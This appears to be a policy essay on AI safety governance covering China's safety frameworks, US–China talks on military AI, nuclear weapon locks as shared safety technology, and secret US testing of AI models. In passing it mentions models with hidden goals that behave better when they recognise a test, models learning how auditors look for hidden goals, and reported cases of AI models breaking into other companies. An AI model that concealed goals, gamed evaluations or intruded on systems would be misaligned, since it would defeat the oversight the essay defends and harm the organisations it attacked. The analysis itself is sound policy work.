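One reading is that the pairing has given safety a lasting place in the Chinese state. TC260's work on standards supports this. Sheehan and Singer note that, only four months after releasing the first framework, the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second framework came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a risk-grading standard. A Five-Year Plan also lasts longer than most research grants, whereas Britain's alignment fund may not hold a second round.

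AI safety can have a lasting place in China's policy and still be a low priority. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of advanced models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is consistent with companies working hardest on the faults that regulators check.

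A second reading is that "security" mainly means political control, and the pattern of enforcement supports this reading best. Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser reasons. Regulators had registered more than 300 generative AI services by early 2025, but they have no comparable system for checking whether a model has hidden goals.

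The rules also apply at the wrong stage of development to guard against an AI takeover. They cover companies that offer AI services, but exempt scientific research and the release of models that anyone can download. This makes sense if the danger is that the public will read something forbidden, because the public can't use a model that is still in a laboratory. But a dangerously capable model would first exist in a laboratory, before the rules applied to it.

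Some work on censorship has wider benefits. A company that has trained its model not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre can use similar training to stop it explaining how to make nerve gas. The Communist Party's desire for control also gives it a selfish reason to fear misaligned AI, since a system that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. But censors judge a model only by its answers, which may not reveal a hidden goal.

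The third reading is that China talks about safety to win friends, sell technology and get American chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to the two governments' first AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Both frameworks came with official English translations, and the 2017 plan encouraged Chinese companies to lead the writing of international standards. If Indonesian or Kenyan regulators adopt a Chinese safety test, Chinese companies will already know how to pass it.

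Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second framework is mainly for domestic use, and the standards that followed suggest they are right. Diplomacy explains CnAISDA and the proposed world organisation quite well, but not why TC260 wrote detailed emergency procedures for Chinese companies or released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before a major United Nations meeting.

Some analysts have discussed a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its chip export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Such a deal might lead to real precautions, but the prospect of one could also discourage China from taking them on its own, because it could no longer offer precautions it had already taken in exchange for looser controls.

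The joint-product model gives a clearer prediction for China than for the United States. China has about 17 percent of the world's population and economic output, so it would receive about that share of a global benefit by either measure. In the earlier example, China would value the reliability work at 1.24 and fund it at a cost of 1. It would value superhuman alignment at only 0.68 and not fund it. If the reliability work made alignment research more productive, the value of alignment research to China would rise to 1.02, just enough to justify the cost.

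China's approach is close to this. It has binding standards for the AI its citizens use, growing work on agents, and some research on loss of control that no regulation requires. It has not announced anything like Britain's fund for aligning future systems. Political control increases the skew, because a chatbot that protects the party benefits the Chinese leadership but nobody abroad.

### After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen

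Official AI talks between the United States and China stopped after the Geneva meeting. In May 2026, Trump visited China and the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety.

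Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second might cover only the decision to start a large attack. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, that people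 would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work. Being "involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or presses a button within three seconds. By the looser standard, the Patriot crews of 2003 were also involved. If the two armies want an officer's approval to be meaningful, they will need systems that can explain their advice truthfully and indicate when they are uncertain. That would give both governments a reason to fund interpretability research, but nobody has announced any money for it.

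The agreement has not reduced competition between the two countries. The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the promise, but also argued that American laboratories must stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to discuss. They could make the promise much clearer by agreeing on which weapons it covers.

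## Locks on nuclear weapons: when rivals shared safety technology

The United States once wanted a military rival to copy its safety technology. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and within months a Pentagon official described them publicly, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear. The locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), are a joint product because they gave the president firmer command of American weapons and also made it less likely that someone without authority would start a nuclear war, which benefited every country.

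### What the locks do

A nuclear weapon with a permissive action link (PAL) won't work until someone enters the right code. A headquarters can keep the code and release it only with an order to fire, so the soldiers guarding the weapon can't use it on their own. The lock doesn't prevent an accidental explosion in a crash or a fire, which designers guard against with other devices.

Kennedy's order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on what a lock might be for. Wiesner listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

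- to stop a single mentally ill person from firing a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirement that the United States control it
- to stop American or allied troops from using it without permission in a crisis or a battle
- to make it useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the locks available in 1962 would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They couldn't fully achieve the fourth aim, which required a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

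### Why Kennedy wanted them, and who objected

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, under the formal custody of American soldiers. Late that year, members of Congress toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. As the story is usually told, they saw an allied pilot sitting in a plane loaded with nuclear bombs, guarded by one young American with a rifle. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

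At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that Agnew had suggested an electronic lock under American control to protect against seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt". According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that by 1 May Kennedy had decided to resume sending them. On 6 June he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

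Wiesner had priced five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the most urgent cases, such as allied bombers on alert. Locks for every weapon assigned to allied forces would cost $10.2 million. Kennedy chose the widest option, which cost $23.4 million, or roughly $250 million in today's money, and also covered weapons assigned to American forces, which accounted for more than half of the total.

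Those locks met the most resistance. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wrote that existing controls were satisfactory. John Pender of the State Department read their paper and came away feeling that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", according to a National Security Archive summary that OpEd News reprinted.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the 1962 hearing that American forces could be "disarmed in effect" if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters they depended on. This was a reasonable worry, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris, according to Holifield. The committee had promoted the locks but opposed putting them on weapons that were aboard American ships or entirely under American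 control.

Wiesner's memo partly answers Lemnitzer. The lock was simple enough not to make the weapon itself less reliable, and in an emergency the president could give the codes to American officers in the field. But the president would have to do so before the telephone lines went down. The locks moved control from commanders to the president, so people in the same government could disagree about whether the locks benefited the country at all.

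Progress was slow. In August 1963, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* postponed a decision on locks for long-range missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the launch codes for those missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, the U.S. defense secretary learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no permissive action links (PALs). The national benefit was enough for the United States to start adopting locks without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, but the armed forces still moved slowly.

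### Telling the Soviet Union

An unauthorised Soviet attack would probably have hit the United States or one of its allies, so Washington had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a speech at the University of Michigan. He explained the principle but gave no designs. The United States gave up almost nothing by sharing this, and it also told Moscow that American weapons were under control.

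Nobody knows with much confidence what sharing the technology achieved. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but its leaders had always kept tight control of nuclear weapons and might have developed the locks without foreign help. Research grants raise the same question of additionality, since they may fund work that would have happened anyway.

American help became much more practical after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States paid for protective blankets for Russian warheads, safer railway wagons and equipment for dealing with accidents. Scientists from the two countries' rival weapons programs began to work together on security.

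### China asks, and the United States refuses

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to build a similar relationship with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China's first request for the locks. In the early 1980s Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

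The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason to refuse China the locks. It forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China exploded a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. It also forbids handing over nuclear weapons or control of them, but giving China locks for its own bombs would not do that. American laws on nuclear secrets were probably the bigger obstacle.

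By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China built its weapons mainly to be reliable. It depended on careful handling for safety, because its designers apparently hadn't made the weapons safe in an accident. Chinese weapons scientists said they were interested in working on both safety and security, and Hecker recommended weapons safety as one of four subjects for cooperation.

The State Department limited the first projects to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the work, and many people in Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. In Beijing in June 1998, the United States and China jointly demonstrated ways to protect nuclear materials. The following year a congressional investigation concluded in the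 Cox Report that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the joint programme collapsed.

Hecker's group also guessed in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, China got the locks despite the American refusal, and the United States had no part in the work. Contact has since shrunk further. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, reports that rivalry has derailed official engagement on the subject. American and Chinese experts still meet, most recently in July 2026 at a centre near Beijing that their governments jointly opened ten years earlier.

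### Guards for Pakistan, but no American locks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or sympathetic insiders might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money went on things like helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors and training.

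The administration also debated sharing PALs with Pakistan and decided against it. Officials cited legal restrictions, and some feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks. The treaty was a better reason for refusing Pakistan than it had been for refusing China, because it doesn't recognise Pakistan, which first tested in 1998, as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officers worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon. Pakistan says it has developed its own codes.

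### How much does the helper have to reveal?

The United States described its locks to the Soviet Union at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, but withheld them from Pakistan when the two countries were partners in the war in Afghanistan. Friendship doesn't explain these decisions very well. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and international politics, looks for the explanation in the technology.

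He argues that a state can share a safety method more easily if it can separate the method from sensitive knowledge about how its weapons work. A speech can convey the idea of a lock, but fitting an advanced one takes practical knowledge of the rest of the weapon, which engineers usually pass on by working side by side. They then need to know one another well enough to judge what they can safely discuss. American and Russian scientists had time to develop that trust in the 1990s, whereas American and Chinese scientists lost contact before they reached the subject of warhead safety.

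| Kind of help | What the helper may have to reveal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, detectors and training | Almost nothing about weapon design | Given to Pakistan; demonstrated with China in 1998 |
| The idea of a coded lock | The principle | Described publicly in 1962 |
| An advanced lock inside a weapon | How the lock and the weapon work together | Withheld from China and Pakistan |
| A warhead that is safer in an accident | Parts of the warhead's design | Hecker proposed work on weapons safety with China, but it never began |

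Engineers attached the first locks to existing weapons, then realised that a thief might bypass them, so they built later locks deep inside the weapons. This made the locks more secure but also harder to share, because they were more closely tied to secret designs.

China's last nuclear tests show how hard it can be to separate safety from military capability. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. They carried one out that same week without telling him. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose book Hecker cites, writes that the test was of a more advanced warhead, of a kind that later let China put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate explosives that are less likely to go off by accident. An American adviser could hardly have helped the test programme with safety without also helping it develop more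 advanced warheads.

Ding's argument explains why PALs were harder to share than guards and detectors, but it rests on a handful of cases, and politics changed along with the technology. Hecker's account gives politics more weight. The State Department narrowed the Chinese programme before anyone had tried to share a complicated safety device. The Cox Report then ended work on protecting nuclear materials, even though such work reveals about as little as any nuclear help can. Separability seems to make sharing possible without making a government willing to share.

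### The case against helping

A safer arsenal may be easier to deploy. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies because he worried that the weapons weren't secure, and resumed once locks were on the way. The armed forces eventually accepted PALs, partly because they could spread out locked weapons in a crisis without giving up control of them. By 1971 the United States had about 7,300 nuclear weapons in Europe, far more than when Kennedy took office, though a change in NATO strategy also contributed to the increase.

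This is the same risk compensation that can make dependable AI weapons more dangerous, but locks probably still reduce the overall risk of unauthorised use. If a lock cuts the chance of unauthorised use by 90 percent per weapon, an army would have to deploy ten times as many weapons to cancel the benefit. Locks don't prevent accidents, however, so an army that deploys three times as many weapons should expect about three times as many crashes and fires involving one.

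Another objection is that help gives away secrets. The Cox Report made this the main American fear, but the Chinese also had reason to be suspicious. Agnew took rock samples from the test site home for Los Alamos to analyse, and three of the five Americans who visited in 1990 had connections to intelligence work. Even if the offer is sincere, a country that accepts help with its weapons may have to show a rival where they are weak, which the rival could exploit in a war.

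Help might also reward countries for building nuclear weapons. Pakistan had tested its weapons in defiance of American pressure, and open help with its warheads would have come close to accepting it as a nuclear power. Other governments might want that acceptance very much, though none would start a weapons programme just to get equipment such as night-vision goggles. Agnew thought that any country with nuclear weapons should get help to prevent unauthorised use, since refusing wouldn't make the weapons disappear. He is right about countries that already have them. Whether an open offer would tempt others depends on what else comes with it, so quiet help with guards and storage is easier to defend than a public agreement on warheads.

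### Is AI similar?

Ding and others have used the history of PALs to argue that the United States and China could share some AI safety methods. The test of separability does apply to AI. Two governments could exchange warnings about accidents, or agree on how to report them, without revealing how to train a better model. Training on human feedback would fail the test, because it also made OpenAI's models much easier to sell.

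The comparison is weakest for misalignment. A lock stops people from using a bomb without permission, and the bomb won't look for a way around the lock because it has no goals of its own. The closest equivalent in AI is protecting a model from theft or unauthorised use, which would do nothing about a hidden goal the model had learned in training. Engineers could also check that a lock worked before telling anyone about it. Nobody has a method as dependable for aligning a superhuman system, so for now rivals could share only partial results and failures.

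Ownership is different too. In 1962 governments controlled both the weapons and the secrets, so an official could choose to describe the locks. Private companies build most advanced AI models and may refuse to share a safety method that gives them an advantage. But China can already read published AI research without an agreement, so for much of this work the US government only has to avoid making the results secret. That choice has become more pressing since June 2026, when the United States began testing some AI models in secret.

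## Secret testing of AI models in the United States since June 2026

American testing of AI models for dangerous abilities has become more secretive since 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Other governments and companies could use what a government learns from such tests, and they get that knowledge free if it publishes the results. A government that classifies the results keeps most of the national benefit but gives up much of the global benefit.

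### What the order set up

The order was mainly a response to hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than anyone could fix them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The final version allows 30 days.

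*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, calls for a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

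Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may get a model later than these partners do, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Christopher Koopman, who runs the think tank Abundance Institute, objected that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label, which comes from a test it "can't see or contest". The government also has stronger tools than the order, such as export controls, which it used in June to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company improved their security (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model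 evaluation framework*).

### How much had been public before?

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models for the government. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, but that it would keep evaluating models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

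Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a 26 June letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked that CAISI be free to publish its research where possible. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. His arguments for openness were almost entirely about national benefits.

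The pause affected less than it might seem, because CAISI had never published most of its work. In May its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives no figure for how many were public. At least five had led to public reports:

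- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested jointly with Britain in 2024
- OpenAI's o1, also tested with Britain in 2024
- several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026.

About one in eight of the tests was made public. The share was probably smaller for American models, since three of the five public reports were about Chinese ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

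CAISI also published again within weeks of the reported pause. In July it released a report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and another with Britain's AI Security Institute on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both reports compare the Chinese model with American ones and conclude that it is behind. The government therefore kept publishing the results that helped American companies compete, and this skew in what it shares resembles the skew in what governments fund.

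### From August to December

The order also called for a framework explaining how developers would work with the government. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

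On 4 August, White House staff briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that weren't invited learned nothing, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Nolan (2026) reported critics' fear that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. The secrecy harms the United States itself, because a small American company with a good model may not know which rules it will face.

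The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to see it. The government sent 132 pages of records, which were almost entirely blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

By December the government had divided the work. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI). It is responsible for "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The centre still helps produce public tests and methods. In October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes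 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, open for comment until 22 February.

The NSA does the secret testing. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On 6 December, VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks it shows good judgement.

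### Why a state might keep too much secret

Suppose the state in the earlier worked example has paid 1 for reliability work and must decide whether to publish it. The state receives a fifth of any global benefit. Secrecy raises the national benefit, because rivals can't copy the work, but lowers the global one. These numbers are invented:

| | Published | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| National benefit (N) | 0.9 | 1.3 |
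| Global benefit (G) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Benefit to the state (0.2G + N) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Net gain to the world (G + N − 1) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The state classifies the work to gain 0.1, and the world loses 1.1. In general, a self-interested state will choose secrecy when

increase in N > s × decrease in G

where s is its share of the global benefit. Here 0.4 is greater than 0.2 × 1.5, which is 0.3. If the state's share were only 4 percent, any national gain above 0.06 would be enough. The national benefit that persuaded the state to fund the research can thus also persuade it to hide the results.

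Other countries can't free ride on results they never see, so they may pay for their own research. This could raise total spending on safety, but much of the extra money would go toward rediscovering what the Americans already knew.

The table may also overstate the benefit of secrecy, because a state is more likely to rely on a mistaken result if nobody outside can check it. In 2020, researchers were able to break 13 published defences against attacks on AI because the inventors had explained how the defences worked. If a government had classified those defences, its own army might have kept trusting them. If such mistakes reduce the state's benefit from secrecy by just 0.2, from 1.4 to 1.2, even a self-interested state gains more by publishing.

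Because CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), another laboratory could repeat the tests and dispute CAISI's choices. CAISI explained that it used a special prompt from the Chinese developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5–10 percent lower without it. It also warned that its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Only people with a security clearance can learn to evaluate models by running a classified test, but one of CAISI's hacking tests, with 285 difficult challenges, is public, so a student in Nairobi could learn by running it on any model she can download.

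CAISI also depends on tests and software that others share openly. It ran some of the tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and took another test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. If every government classified its testing tools, the United States would have to build more of its own.

### What should stay secret?

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than others, so it helps to consider dangerous-capability results, test questions, safety methods and incident reports separately.

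#### Dangerous-capability results

A test result can be anything from a single score to working instructions for an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, so hospitals and small firms could learn from the result that more attackers would soon have such help. A criminal would learn which model to try, which he could also find out by trying several, but not how to break into anything.

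Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. In 2026 at least three AI companies told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. This stayed secret for months. In December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses but did not explain them.

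This seems the right way to divide the information. A bank in Brazil needs to know that it should switch to newer encryption, but it doesn't need the mathematics. Because of the delay, anyone who would have acted on the warning in August lost several months, but an early warning might have led other governments to look for the same weaknesses before there was clear advice on what to do.

Secrecy may also be necessary to get any results. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, so that testers can see the full danger. A company might refuse if it expected the government to publish the results before the model's release. The government could address this concern by publishing after release, as CAISI did with its first joint reports with Britain.

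#### Test questions

Secrecy makes the most sense for test questions. If the questions are public, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score will no longer show what it can do on new problems. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 on two programming tests suggest how much this might matter:

| Test | Are the problems public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
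| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench | No | 42% | 61% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the public test but scored little more than half as much on the private one, PortBench. Z.ai may have trained the model too closely on familiar problems, but the gap doesn't prove this, because PortBench also measures a different skill, rewriting a program in another language. CAISI found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on some tests that weren't in DeepSeek's own report.

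Keeping test questions private also helps testers detect misalignment, because a model trained on text about a test may recognise it and behave better than it otherwise would.

The world loses little when only a test's questions are secret. CAISI described what PortBench measures and how it scores answers, so another government could write its own version. A network of government bodies from countries including Kenya and Japan shares testing practices, without needing to share questions, in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

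The order keeps both the test questions and the threshold for a covered model secret. Classifying the threshold makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets and applies this standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. If the threshold were too high, a dangerous model could pass and outside experts would have no way of noticing.

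#### Safety methods

Classification reduces the value of AI safety methods the most, because it keeps other developers from using them. Suppose NSA engineers found a reliable way to detect hidden goals in a model. A misaligned model built in France or China would still endanger Americans, so the United States should want developers there to use the method too. The United States had the same reason to tell the Soviet Union about locks on nuclear weapons.

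One argument for secrecy is that attackers can plan around a defence they have read about. Since the nineteenth century, designers of codes have assumed that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. AI defences rarely work when attackers know that much, so a company could publish the general design of a monitor but keep its exact settings private, or delay publication until it has a replacement.

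Future models might also learn from published research how auditors look for hidden goals. Some test designers add a distinctive code to their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data, and safety researchers could do the same. But this works only if developers apply the filter, and people may discuss the research on other websites without the code.

#### Incident reports

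In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models, and by 6 August Meta had disclosed one too. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the others to check their records. If OpenAI had reported only to a classified government office, its competitors might not have known what to look for.

A detailed report can also help attackers if it describes a weakness that nobody has fixed. In software security, people who find a flaw usually tell those who can fix it, then publish after a set time. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate this process for software flaws, including the distribution of fixes, but no similar arrangement for AI systems that misbehave. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that a hidden framework won't help people distinguish user error from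 an unforeseeable problem with the model.

Companies may also report less if they expect embarrassment. One possible solution is to publish results without naming the models. The Chinese government think tank CAICT tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and found serious risks, but most of its published results are anonymous, as ChinAI notes. Developers can still learn from such results which faults to look for, but a hospital choosing a model gets much less help, and a company with an unusually safe model gets no credit for it.

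### Can alignment be public while capabilities stay private?

Some AI companies have long proposed a division of this kind. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less research because of safety and security concerns, but to put more emphasis on sharing research on safety, policy and standards. Anthropic has published much of its alignment research but has generally not disclosed how it makes its models more capable.

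The Pentagon does something similar with AI Forge. DARPA published that programme's agenda the day before Trump signed the order, and research teams are supposed to release their results openly. One part of the Pentagon is thus paying for public safety methods while another runs secret tests. The two policies are compatible if secrecy covers only the tests.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus argues that rival companies and countries can share some safety research while giving up little competitive advantage. The first edition, from 2025, sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Research on building trustworthy systems is probably the hardest to share, because it overlaps most with what companies sell. Assessment research can reveal how capable a model is, but rivals can share a method of testing for deception without sharing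 their results.

Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examined which technical safety research geopolitical rivals could do together. They worried that cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They thought shared protocols and methods for verifying what another country is doing might be suitable for cooperation. Verification is a good candidate because a country can't reassure a rival with a method it keeps secret.

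The main objection is that nobody can cleanly separate alignment research from capability research. Training on human feedback began as alignment research and helped create ChatGPT. Under a strict rule against publishing anything that makes a model more useful, OpenAI and DeepMind would have kept the method secret, and other developers would have had to find their own way to make models follow instructions. Under a loose rule, a company could publish its best commercial ideas as safety research, or keep its safety research secret by calling it commercial.

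A government could decide whether to publish each result by asking how much it would help someone build a more dangerous system and how much safer it would make other people's systems. Publishing a test for hidden goals would usually be easy to justify. It would be harder to justify publishing a cheaper way to train a model to carry out long military operations without supervision, even if the method also made the model more obedient. Some cases would still be difficult, but officials could start by publishing the easy ones.

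### Secrecy in a government AI project

The stakes would be higher if the government built the most advanced AI itself. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would eventually set up such a project. He argued for strict security to prevent China from stealing the technology and to preserve a comfortable lead, which would give Americans time to solve safety problems.

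This is a serious argument for keeping the model and its training recipe secret, but a much weaker one for keeping alignment research secret. If Americans publish a way to detect hidden goals, China gets a safer model but not necessarily a more capable one, so the American lead survives. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a secret project was using its lead to improve safety, and officials under pressure to win a war might use it to build weapons instead.

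Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, argued in 2025 that training very advanced AI in secret would be unsafe. Only a small group of insiders could look for signs of misalignment, and those who controlled the AI could gain enormous power before anyone else knew about it. He wanted more of the scientific community to see the evidence and criticise the case for safety.

Supporters of a secret project could reply that secret laboratories can still employ many critics. America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have reviewed each other's classified work for decades. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for the NSA's tests. Research centres that already do secret government work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors, and agencies would still make the final decision. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish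 the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

These assessors would be a clear improvement because they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they check. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work, so they might hesitate to tell it that its standard was wrong. They would also be mostly American. Britain's alignment fund received applications from researchers in 42 countries, many of whom could never get an American security clearance.

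So far, alignment research has probably lost little to secrecy, because the order's classified tests measure hacking ability, not hidden goals. That could change as military use grows. On 5 June Trump directed national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. Engineers who work on this inside classified networks may discover methods that every developer needs, and those methods will stay secret unless someone decides to release them. Congress could make release easier by requiring a review of each classified safety method after, say, six months, in which officials would have to justify keeping it secret.
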